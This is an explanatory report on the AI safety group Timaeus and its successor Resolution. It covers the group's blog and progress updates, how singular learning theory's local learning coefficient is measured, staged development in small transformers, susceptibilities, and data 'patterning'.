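# The Timaeus blog and its research on singular learning theory

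## What is the Timaeus blog, and how did it report its research?

Timaeus was a nonprofit research organisation that worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Its members applied singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of learning founded by Sumio Watanabe, to neural networks. They published on timaeus.co and on two discussion sites for AI safety, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, to found a larger organisation, now called Resolution.

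The organisation began in October 2023 with a post under the title *Announcing Timaeus*. In the LessWrong version Timaeus presented a core team of three: Jesse Hoogland as executive director, Stan van Wingerden for operations and finance, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel for strategy and outreach. The post credited the research agenda to Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In the version for the Effective Altruism Forum, Timaeus placed Murfet in the core team as research director, which probably explains why later accounts speak of four founders. The money came from a $142,000 grant through the funding platform Manifund. (Timaeus later gave its initial budget as $145,000.)

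By February 2024 the team had six people and enough money to last until October, and it paid salaries well below the norm in AI safety. A year later it had eight people and about $2.5 million for 2025. In a job advertisement from the spring of 2026, Timaeus (2026) described a team of about 20 across Berkeley, Melbourne, London and elsewhere, with funding from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the UK AISI and others.

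### Developmental interpretability

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers by repeating one step many thousands of times. In each step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a formula combines its errors into a single number called the loss, and an algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training.

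Timaeus mostly studied transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of words or word fragments, and components called attention heads let the computation at one position use information from other positions. The procedures a transformer uses to predict the next word form during training and are not written by anyone. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these procedures are.

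Much of that research starts from the finished network. Developmental interpretability instead studies a network's internal structure through how it forms during training, by comparing successive checkpoints. The approach is modelled on developmental biology, in which embryologists learn about an organ by watching it grow. Timaeus (2025) likewise argued that changes during a network's development are a rich source of information about its final state. Timaeus tracked these changes using quantities from SLT, chiefly the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures the effective complexity of one solution, rather than relying on behaviour alone. It used these quantities because SLT offers an account of how the loss landscape, the surface formed by the loss over all possible parameter settings, controls what a network learns.

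At the launch the idea was narrower. Timaeus wrote that "phase transitions organize learning", and hoped that finding these transitions would lead to tests that could stop dangerous capabilities or values from developing. A researcher on the agenda explained in the comments that the term covered two different things. The first is visible during training, when the loss stays on a plateau and then drops because the network has moved away from one solution and towards another. The second comes from Bayesian statistics, where a learner starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings and updates it with data. In this kind of transition, the probability shifts suddenly from one region of settings to another once the number of examples passes a critical size. The researcher conceded that nobody had yet established the Bayesian kind outside toy networks, but thought that people could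 be "reasonably confident" it exists there.

### What the site contained

On 19 January 2026, Timaeus' *Latest News* page listed 63 items together, newest first: 25 blog entries, 16 papers, 13 videos and nine events. Sorting them by year shows how the group's output changed.

| Year | Essays, guides and updates | Job advertisements | Papers | Videos | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
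| 2024 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2025 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| 2026 (to 19 January) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of the blog's 25 entries are older than Timaeus itself. Hoogland wrote six of them alone, including "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick" and "The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'". Liam Carroll, then an independent researcher, wrote a five-part introduction to SLT in June 2023. Timaeus described the blog on its home page as posts by people associated with developmental interpretability "since before the agenda was conceived". The last entry that is not a job advertisement is a set of exercises from 30 August 2024. By January 2026, all four blog posts on the home page were job advertisements.

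In the first two years, papers tended to come with an essay. "You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong" (October 2023) explained the paper that introduced the LLC, and "Stagewise Development in Neural Networks" (March 2024) came six weeks after a paper on the same subject. The twelve papers of 2025 have no accompanying essays on the site. The news page listed each paper's title, lead author and date, and the home page added a one-sentence summary of the latest few. Talks filled some of the gap, with seven videos in 2025, including a seminar on *Programs as Singularities* and another on susceptibilities, which measure how a model responds to small changes in its data. A newcomer in 2026 would have found readable introductions to the ideas of 2023, but mainly technical papers and recordings for the newer ones.

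Timaeus posted all three of its progress updates on the forums, including *Timaeus in 2024*, which is missing from the January 2026 news page. In that update, Timaeus also pointed to LessWrong posts about three of its papers, on estimating the LLC, stages in transformers, and transformers that sort lists. Job advertisements also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The news page is not a full bibliography, as it omits a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues on a toy model that Timaeus relied on in its first update. Such gaps are too small to account for the increase from two papers in 2024 to twelve in 2025.

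### Three progress updates

*Announcing Timaeus* is a prospectus. Its most useful passage, under the question "Are phase transitions really the key?", gives the strongest objection Timaeus knew to its own agenda: phase transitions do occur in training, but it was unclear how common they are and whether they make a good target for alignment work. The founders thought the agenda was worth pursuing if many important structures form in such transitions, and they made finding out whether they do a priority.

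In *Timaeus's First Four Months*, dated 28 February 2024, Timaeus (2024) named two main uncertainties. The first was whether SLT is useful in deep learning at all, because nobody knew if its central quantities could be estimated at sufficient scale or if its predictions held for realistic models. The second was whether structure in networks forms in phase transitions that researchers can detect.

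On the first, the team reported accurate LLC estimates in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. Theory gives the correct LLC for these simplified networks, which makes them useful for checking accuracy, though they are a weak guide to language models. On the second, it reported "hidden" transitions in a language transformer with 3 million parameters and in a transformer with 50,000 parameters that performed linear regression. Because the transitions were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, the team began to use the term "developmental stages", borrowed from developmental biology.

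This is the most informative of the three reports. It gives the questions, the evidence and the point on which the researchers changed their minds. By changing its vocabulary, the team conceded that the picture of abrupt change was partly wrong. It also said that it did not expect all structure to form in stages, and it linked to a critical post about SLT by Joar Skalse. Even so, to have "significantly reduced these uncertainties" was a strong claim to base on such small networks.

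In the same post, Timaeus committed to reporting again in late May 2024. It also committed to having some idea by mid-year whether automated circuit discovery (finding a network's internal mechanisms by algorithm) was feasible, and to analysing GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by the end of the year. The next progress update came in February 2025.

That update, *Timaeus in 2024*, opens by saying that Timaeus had verified basic predictions of SLT, scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters and worked out how the research could serve safety. It lists papers for the first claim. For the second, it describes the engineering in general terms, saying that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements even for large models, but it does not name the models. It does not revisit the May report, GPT-2 or the mid-year verdict on circuit discovery. Two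 research directions that Timaeus had introduced as new a year earlier, "structural generalization" and "geometry of program synthesis", do not appear under those names, although work on Turing machines seems to continue the second.

Timaeus reported no failed experiments or abandoned projects in the three updates, but it did acknowledge limits. In the third, it wrote that its results did not yet show whether the techniques would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or whether the science would make a difference to safety.

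### The targets for 2025

*Timaeus in 2024* ends with a plan for the coming year. Readers can roughly check that plan against the later list of papers, but they may miss results that appear in papers with unrelated titles or that Timaeus shared privately with a partner.

The clearest success is the follow-up work on susceptibilities, which Timaeus expected to finish around April. *Structural Inference*, by Baker and colleagues, uses susceptibilities to interpret small language models and came out on 25 April 2025.

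Timaeus's theoretical goal was a series of papers within a few months. The papers were to establish exact relationships between training data, loss landscape, learning dynamics and learned algorithms for two tractable cases, certain smooth Turing machines and exponential families (a standard class of probability distributions). Murfet and Will Troiani's *Programs as Singularities*, from 10 April, corresponds to the first case, since it treats Turing machines as critical points of a smooth function. In the most ambitious case, Timaeus expected to read features of a program, such as recursion and variable binding, directly from the geometry of the loss landscape. No title on the list mentions this or exponential families.

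Two projects with the UK AISI were also due by April. The first was to study weight exfiltration, the theft of a model's parameters, and whether theory sets a limit on how far a thief could compress them. Urdshals and colleagues' *Compressibility Measures Complexity* takes the approach that Timaeus had proposed, extending to neural networks the principle that the best model is the one with the shortest description. It appeared on 14 October, six months after the target date. The second project, "singular psychometrics", was to distinguish models that pass a test through memorisation from models that generalise, but nothing on the list matches it.

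Timaeus also planned to reach models with tens of billions of parameters, and possibly hundreds of billions, but it probably did not, at least in public. In its 2026 job advertisement, it was still looking for researchers who could take experiments from toy models to more than 10 billion parameters, and for engineers who could work with models on the order of 100 billion. A few months later, the founders of Resolution described Timaeus as connecting theory to practical applications "at billion-parameter scale".

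Work on new techniques for circuit discovery had progressed to a seminar talk, posted by Timaeus in December 2025, in which Hoogland presented an approach based on SLT. The most consequential goal was to demonstrate "concrete safety improvements for current frontier models" within six to twelve months. No paper on the January 2026 list has a title that suggests such a result, and nothing on the news page reviews the year's plan. The 2025 record includes plenty of work on theory and methods, but little on the safety applications that were central to the plan.

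### From Timaeus to Resolution

The new organisation launched as Sequent in June 2026. Its founding team brought together Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AISI; Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team; and Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. In the launch post, Resolution argued that AI companies' experimental programmes were unlikely to give confidence in advance that a superintelligent system would be safe. It proposed both theoretical and empirical projects, with heavy use of AI to speed up the research, and aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

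The founders thought SLT might show when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour (the "knobs"), but that it could not determine what that behaviour should be. For that they looked to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. They did not consider any single approach highly likely to succeed.

Two weeks after the launch, the group changed its name from Sequent to Resolution because it had discovered that a friend's formal verification startup was already using the name Sequent. The group said the new name refers to both an algorithm in logic and the resolution of singularities, a geometric technique that turns a singular shape into one that is easier to analyse.

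In July, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, which described $108 million as the base and $52 million as conditional on hiring success and computing needs. The launch post had set an initial goal of $100 million to $150 million. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) quoted the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The full sum is more than a thousand times the grant Timaeus started with, but it funds a much wider programme than SLT.

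By August, Resolution had "merged with Timaeus" and was approaching 30 staff, according to its recruitment notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Its range of research has kept widening. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a five-person group to develop theory for understanding minds, in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gillen added that joining did not mean endorsing all the other work at Resolution.

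The group now publishes on its own site, resolution.org, and still posts announcements on the forums. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reported on one of the site's research posts in October: AI agents had written about 600,000 lines of computer-checkable proof for the resolution of singularities, in roughly a week and at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution said it was already using the result to extend parts of SLT in support of patterning, its method for choosing training data that produces a desired internal structure. In 2023 Timaeus told a commenter that it did not publish by default and decided project by project. Resolution now intends to publish openly by default, subject to a review for dangerous uses.

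Resolution did not say in its launch, renaming or funding posts whether it would maintain the old site, timaeus.co, or move the essays. Timaeus still gave applicants an email address at that domain in the spring of 2026.

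## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and what did it show about training?

Most of Timaeus's early experiments tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Statisticians traditionally measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters, but this works poorly for neural networks. Engineers can often delete many of a trained network's parameters, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) took such results as evidence that the information in a trained network is largely independent of its parameter count.

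The underlying reason is degeneracy, meaning that the parameters can move in some directions with little or no change in the loss. For example, if a model predicts y = a·b·x, doubling a and halving b leaves every prediction the same, because only the product of a and b affects the predictions. A model with this kind of redundancy is singular, and SLT describes how Bayesian learning works in such models.

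Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, came to the problem from safety. They wanted to compare two models that behave alike in tests but might behave differently elsewhere. Comparing parameters directly does not work, because very different settings can produce the same function, and comparing losses does not work either, because different functions can have the same loss. They looked instead for an invariant, a number that shows two models to be different whenever its values differ. (Equal values are inconclusive.)

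An obvious measure of a solution's complexity is the volume of the basin around it, the region of parameter settings that do almost as well. A broad basin takes less information to locate, so it corresponds to a simpler model. Nobody can compute this volume for a large network. The usual shortcut treats the basin as a smooth bowl and estimates its width from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In neural networks, many, often most, directions have zero curvature, so the bowl formula gives an infinite volume. Adding a small constant makes the answer finite but not correct. Hoogland and van Wingerden instead asked how fast the volume shrinks as the standard for "almost as well" becomes stricter.

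### The volume law

Let w* be a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero, Watanabe's theory gives

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, halving an already small ε adds about λ bits to the number needed to specify the solution. A low λ means good settings remain plentiful even under a strict standard.

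Three small cases show how the law works:

- For the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. A loss that is quadratic in all d parameters has λ = d/2, which is why parameter counting works for classical models. Steeper sides change c but leave λ alone.
- For w⁴, the good settings form an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. An ordinary quadratic parameter contributes 1/2. This one still affects the loss, but it counts for half as much.
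- For w₁²w₂², which is the loss of the model y = a·b·x when the true answer is always zero, the good settings form a cross along the two axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, its area is 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε). The logarithmic part dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The Hessian cannot make these distinctions. At the origin it is zero for both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, yet λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second. But the LessWrong post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* proves that a network with d parameters and a Hessian of rank r has a λ between r/2 and r/2 + (d − r)/4. With a million parameters and a rank of 100,000, λ could be anywhere from 50,000 to 275,000.

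λ measures complexity for a particular architecture and does not measure the difficulty of the task. Lau and colleagues made the point with a one-parameter model that outputs w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ simply returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has λ = 1/16 and the trivial function has λ = 1/2, so by this measure the lookup table is simpler. They thought the example contrived and suspected that real networks are better behaved, a suspicion that bears on the dispute over whether SLT explains generalisation.

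### When a more complex solution wins

In Bayesian learning, the probability that ends up near a given solution depends on its free energy, which for n examples is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss per example. The solution with the lowest free energy receives the most probability. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so a simple, inaccurate solution can dominate at first and lose out later.

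Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simpler solution but a λ that is 10 higher. It becomes the more probable of the two once 0.001·n exceeds 10·log n, which happens near n = 117,000. The odds change quickly around that point. Ignoring smaller terms in the formula, they are roughly 440 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution at 110,000 examples and about 2,000 to 1 against it at 125,000. Timaeus had this kind of Bayesian phase transition in mind when it launched.

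But engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through parameter space rather than weighting all settings by probability. A commenter on Hoogland and van Wingerden's post asked whether the bias towards simple solutions was therefore a property of Bayesian learning, not of neural networks. The reply conceded that the result concerns singular models in the Bayesian setting, but said there were good empirical reasons to expect the same under gradient descent. Lau and colleagues likewise wrote that the role of λ in what a model tends to learn is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, which leaves the formula as a hypothesis for ordinary training.

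### Estimating λ by sampling

Measuring a volume directly is hard in so many dimensions, as the post *Learning coefficient estimation the details* explains, so researchers sample parameter settings near the trained model instead. Lau and colleagues' estimator is

λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

Lₙ is the loss on the n available examples, and E is an average over the local posterior, a probability distribution that favours low-loss settings close to w*. The estimator perturbs the model, measures how much the loss rises on average, and rescales the result.

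This recovers λ because the average excess loss under the local posterior is λ/(nβ), which multiplying by nβ turns into λ. The average follows from the volume law with m = 1, which makes the amount of parameter space at an excess loss of ε proportional to ε^(λ−1). The local posterior multiplies that amount by e^(−nβε). The choice of β comes from Watanabe, who proved that it makes the sampled loss match the free energy in its two leading terms.

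Lau and colleagues drew the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters in a direction that reduces the loss on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters back towards w* with a strength called γ. A step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. The theory assumes a hard boundary around w*, which the pull replaces with a soft one. Lau and colleagues conjectured that this leaves λ unchanged for suitable values of γ, but did not prove it.

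The method was accurate on deep linear networks, as Timaeus's first update had reported. These networks are stacks of matrices with no nonlinear step between them, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived an exact formula for their λ. Across 545 experiments, the estimates followed the theoretical values closely, although some runs diverged. They also followed them when the researchers trained the network first and took the measurement at the point where training ended. The true λ of ResNet18, an image classifier, is not known, so the researchers could only compare its estimates with each other. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower λ̂ and better test accuracy, although the training loss mostly fell to zero under all settings.

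Unlike the true λ, λ̂ depends on the sampling settings. If SGLD's steps are too small, the sampler does not explore enough and λ̂ comes out too low. If they are too large, λ̂ comes out too high or the calculation breaks down. A weak pull lets the sampler escape to a better solution, which can make λ̂ negative, while a strong pull outweighs the effect of the loss's shape on the estimate. Hoogland and van Wingerden warned users to expect these problems and called the estimators "finicky". They cared less about exact values than about ranking models correctly.

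Later users had the same trouble. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) is partly about grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later generalises. Its four experiments needed step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.003, pulls of 1 or 5, and between 400 and 2,000 steps. This tuning is legitimate, but it makes λ̂ values from different experiments hard to compare.

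The most thorough test is a benchmark in *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025). Lau and colleagues had compared estimates at randomly chosen solutions with the lowest λ of any optimal solution of the network, which is only a lower bound on the λ of the chosen solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated solutions of varying degeneracy whose λ they knew exactly, and ran five samplers on them. Every sampler was right on average at some step size. But at those step sizes, a significant fraction of SGLD runs diverged on the most degenerate solutions in networks of about 10 million parameters. SGLD also consistently underestimated λ at highly degenerate solutions.

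A variant of SGLD that borrows from the RMSProp optimiser, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately, did best overall. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked pairs of networks correctly more often, although it overestimated λ at the less degenerate solutions. Its failures were also easier to notice on a small language model, where plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. Timaeus had already reported in February 2025 that techniques from RMSProp improved its measurements on larger models.

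No one has yet explained why any of these samplers works. Existing proofs that SGLD converges require the slope of the loss to grow in a controlled way far from the minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this condition. The good results are experimental, and deep linear networks represent only one kind of degeneracy.

### Stages in two small transformers

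The experiment that most shaped developmental interpretability used plain SGLD. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the two small transformers that Timaeus described in its first update. One was a two-layer language model trained on a large text collection. The other was a regression model. Each of its inputs was a series of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and it had to predict the second number in the next pair.

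The team estimated λ̂ at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary wherever it flattened. This divided each run into five stages. The researchers looked for corresponding changes in behaviour and internal structure only after they had identified the stages.

| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token (word fragment) from the current one alone |
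| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and starts to use position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Ignores the examples and predicts roughly zero |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
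| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Many weights in the final layers fall to zero, and accuracy drops on unusually large inputs |

The induction heads gave the language model a new ability, seen in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where it became better at completing "Dursley" once the name had already appeared. In the fifth stage of each run, the team found no significant change.

The stages were fairly reproducible: the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared in each of five training runs with different random seeds. The Hessian did not reveal three of the four boundaries in the regression model. However, the stage boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the threshold for calling a stretch flat. The authors also looked for matching changes after dividing training into stages, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful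 prediction would have been. They did not claim that other transformers develop in the same way, or that changes in degeneracy cause the changes in structure.

Timaeus made stronger claims on its blog. The accompanying essay, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, presented the stages as validating "a major prediction of SLT" and added, "We now think this is actually going to work." The journal version used more careful wording, which fits the experiment better. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced "Drives" in the title with "and", and described the evidence as "suggestive".

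The procedure also has a technical problem, because λ is defined at a local minimum and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The blog essay calls applying it there "a slight sleight of hand", since the gradients in realistic models never come close to vanishing. A sampler that starts away from a minimum should move to points with lower loss, which should make λ̂ negative.

The researchers got stable estimates by making the pull strong enough. They suggested that this worked either because the checkpoint may be at a critical point for some part of the data, or because the sampler may in effect be measuring a different landscape in which the checkpoint is at rest. They left both explanations to future theory. The language model needed a pull strength, γ, of at least 100, whereas Lau and colleagues suggested 1 to 10 for troublesome cases and warned that large values can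 hide the local geometry. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the models and temperatures differ. It seems safest to read the mid-training curve as an empirical indicator that picks up real changes, rather than as a series of true LLCs. Later work restricted the measurement to single attention heads and kinds of data, which gives a more detailed picture but does not remove this problem.

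### Generalising first, memorising later

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured λ̂ only in finished networks, which are much closer to what the theory requires than networks still in training. They asked whether the trade-off between loss and complexity could explain the order in which a network learns two solutions.

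They again trained transformers on linear regression, this time with 2.65 million parameters and sequences of 16 examples. Each network saw a fixed set of M hidden rules, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, except one, which always saw new rules. A network can either learn ridge regression (a standard method that estimates any rule from the examples, and so works for new rules) or memorise the M rules and work out which best fit the examples. For any finite M, memorising gives the lower loss on the training distribution, but the advantage shrinks as M grows.

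With very few rules, the networks went straight to memorising. For M between 16 and 128, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, with their error on new rules falling and later rising. From M = 362 upwards, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. The networks with 182 and 256 rules were in between.

The free-energy formula suggests why. With few rules, memorising is simpler and more accurate than ridge regression. With more rules, it is still more accurate but also more complex, so training should favour ridge regression early and memorising later. With very many rules, memorising improves accuracy so little that the switch to it should come extremely late. Carroll and colleagues' measurements broadly agreed with this account. λ̂ for the memorising networks rose with M and overtook the value for ridge regression around the point where the temporary solution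 began to appear. Above M = 32, however, it unexpectedly levelled off, and the researchers suspected that those networks had only partially memorised their rules.

This is better evidence than the stages provide, because the theory predicts which solution should come first and how that should change with M. It also shows where the Bayesian analogy may break down. According to the formula, every network with a finite number of rules should eventually memorise them, because with enough data the solution with lower loss is always favoured. The networks with 362 or more rules never did. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether these networks needed more training or more capacity, whether they had lost the ability to change, or whether gradient descent follows a different principle from Bayesian learning. They concluded that loss and λ are both central to some law of training whose exact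 form is not yet known.

That law would also have to cover transitions in which complexity falls, as it did in the third language stage and the two late regression stages. Grokking is the best-known candidate for such a transition. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact formulas for λ in quadratic networks, a simple kind of nonlinear network, and treats memorising and generalising as two basins with almost no loss but different complexity. Its measurements of λ over training track the arrival of generalisation. But when two solutions have equal loss, the leading terms of the free energy are lower for the simpler one at every n, so they do not explain why a network memorises first or why it takes so long to move to the generalising solution.

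## How did the work move from measuring models to steering them?

A complexity curve for a whole network can show that something changed during training, but not which part changed or which data it was responding to. Timaeus developed finer measurements to answer those questions. By 2026 its researchers were using these measurements to choose training data that would produce a particular structure.

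### The complexity of a single attention head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted the LLC in two ways. To measure one attention head, they let the sampler change only that head's weights. To measure complexity for one kind of text, such as computer code, they calculated the loss on that text alone. A refined LLC can use either restriction or both.

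They studied the small language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five training stages. It has two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward blocks, which most transformers have. Early in training the heads had similar refined LLCs, but their curves gradually separated. An algorithm that sorted the curves by shape grouped together heads that did the same job. The team had identified these jobs by other means. Some heads attend to the previous token or the current one, and two are induction heads. The rest mostly help to predict multigrams, which are common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with other tokens in between.

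In the second layer, the heads with low refined LLCs follow simple rules, such as induction or matching an opening bracket with a closing one, while those with high refined LLCs have memorised more multigrams. The refined LLC therefore roughly tracks the length of a description of what each head does.

The two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. The team predicted that this head would specialise in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head and looked at which predictions suffered most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters. This is better evidence than the training stages had provided, because the team predicted the specialisation from the LLC and confirmed it with a different method.

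They also looked for cooperation between the layers. A single head can handle simple multigrams, but longer ones may need several heads, and the team suspected that this cooperation would displace what heads had learned about simple ones. To track this, they measured refined LLCs on data generated by a one-layer transformer, which can handle only the simpler multigrams. They found evidence of a previously unknown "multigram circuit" spanning both layers, and other interpretability techniques supported the finding.

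The estimates had the same weaknesses as before, so the team relied on the ranking of heads rather than on the numbers themselves.

### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC still summarises a head's relation to a whole body of text in one number. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to single tokens. They took the term susceptibility from physics, where it measures, for example, how much a material's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. The network takes the place of the material, and a small change in the data, such as giving slightly more weight to one token in one context, takes the place of the field.

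For a component C, usually an attention head, the susceptibility to a token is

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

Here φ is the rise in overall loss when only C's weights change, ℓ is the loss on that token, and L is the average loss on all the data. The covariance, taken over the local posterior, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

Baker and colleagues define χ as the rate at which the average of φ changes as the data shifts towards the token. The covariance gives the same value because extra weight on a token shifts the posterior towards parameter settings that predict it well. If those settings also tend to have a low φ, the average of φ falls. Researchers can therefore estimate χ by sampling around the existing model, without training a new one.

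Suppose SGLD draws three altered versions of a head, which raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. On one particular token, the loss rises by 0, 0.2 and 0.4 more than the average does. The covariance is about 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. Damage to the head is especially bad for this prediction, which suggests that the head helps to make it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. A positive value suggests that the head works against the prediction, which they call suppression. (They apply these labels after subtracting each head's average over all tokens.)

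The average of φ is, up to a scaling factor, the estimated refined LLC of the component, so a susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that LLC changes as the data changes. Susceptibilities give much more detail than the LLC. A model with 16 heads has 16 signed susceptibilities for every token in every context, and two heads of equal complexity can have quite different profiles.

Baker and colleagues arranged these numbers in a response matrix and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mostly reflected word boundaries, to which all the heads responded in much the same way. The second component separated the heads involved in induction from the others in all four independently trained models that the team examined. This is a real success because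 the researchers had not specified what the analysis should look for, although the component accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in one layer and 0.4% in the other.

The team also found that susceptibilities barely correlate with the damage caused by removing a head, and concluded that the measurements contain new information. The low correlation could also mean that susceptibilities are a poor guide to what a head does, but the induction result is evidence against that.

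### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 collections of text and code. They then linked each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

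The search produced 510 clusters that Gordon and colleagues judged interpretable. One contains the endings in "I'm" and "I've", and another the opening brackets of mathematical functions. Full stops used as decimal points are in a different cluster from those that end a sentence after a variable. In their view, tokens cluster when they follow their contexts "for similar reasons" and the model has learned to respond to the pattern they share.

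The team checked the clusters by comparing them with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations (the numbers it calculates as it processes text) using a few items at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers label these items, called features, by looking at the text that activates them. Half of the clusters matched a feature from autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family.

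A sparse autoencoder works from activations, while susceptibilities are calculated by perturbing the weights and measuring the loss. Because the methods use different information, a group of tokens that both pick out is unlikely to be an artefact of either one. But the agreement does not show that the model uses the group in its calculations. Decimal points, for example, follow regular patterns in written text, so any method sensitive to those patterns might separate them from other full stops. To show that a model relies on such a distinction, researchers would have to intervene on the part of the model thought to make it. The unmatched half is also hard to interpret, because the clusters and the features come from different models and either method may miss things that the other detects.

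The clusters remained coherent in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is evidence that they are not specific to one small network, but it cannot show what else the larger models had learned.

### Patterning

If researchers know how each change in the data affects each structure, they can work backwards from a structure they want to the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026) introduced this approach in *Patterning* as the "dual" of interpretability.

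Take a model with two structures and two kinds of data. Adding one unit of the first kind of data raises the first structure by 2 and leaves the second alone. Adding one unit of the second kind raises both by 1. The response matrix is [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. To raise the second structure by 1 without affecting the first, the data changes a and b must satisfy

2a + b = 0 and b = 1

The solution is a = −0.5 and b = 1. Only the second kind of data affects the second structure, so the solution adds one unit of it. That also raises the first structure by 1. Removing half a unit of the first kind cancels that increase.

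In practice, a response matrix has a few rows for structures and thousands of columns for training examples, so many changes to the data would give the same result. Wang and Murfet use the pseudo-inverse, which generalises the ordinary matrix inverse and gives the smallest of these changes. If no change to the data can reach the target exactly, it gives the closest approximation. In their May 2026 primer, *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet call this a "linearized solution" to the problem.

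Weak responses make the prescribed changes large and sensitive to measurement error. If the second kind of data raised the second structure by only 0.1, the solution would be a = −5 and b = 10. If a noisy measurement put that response at 0.05, the prescribed changes would double. Elliott and Murfet warn that the inverse can be unreliable even when the estimates of the matrix are sound, and they recommend ridge regularisation, a standard correction.

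#### Speeding up and delaying a circuit

Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit, which lets a model continue "the cat sat down, then the" with "cat". The circuit consists of the induction heads in the second layer and the first-layer heads they rely on to record the token before each position.

The second principal component of the response matrix had already linked this circuit to particular tokens, such as rare biological terms on their second appearance. The researchers retrained the 3-million-parameter model four times at each of four settings, multiplying the loss on the most strongly linked tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a multiplier of 0, and formed earlier and more strongly with 2 or 4. The unmodified models usually had one induction head, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

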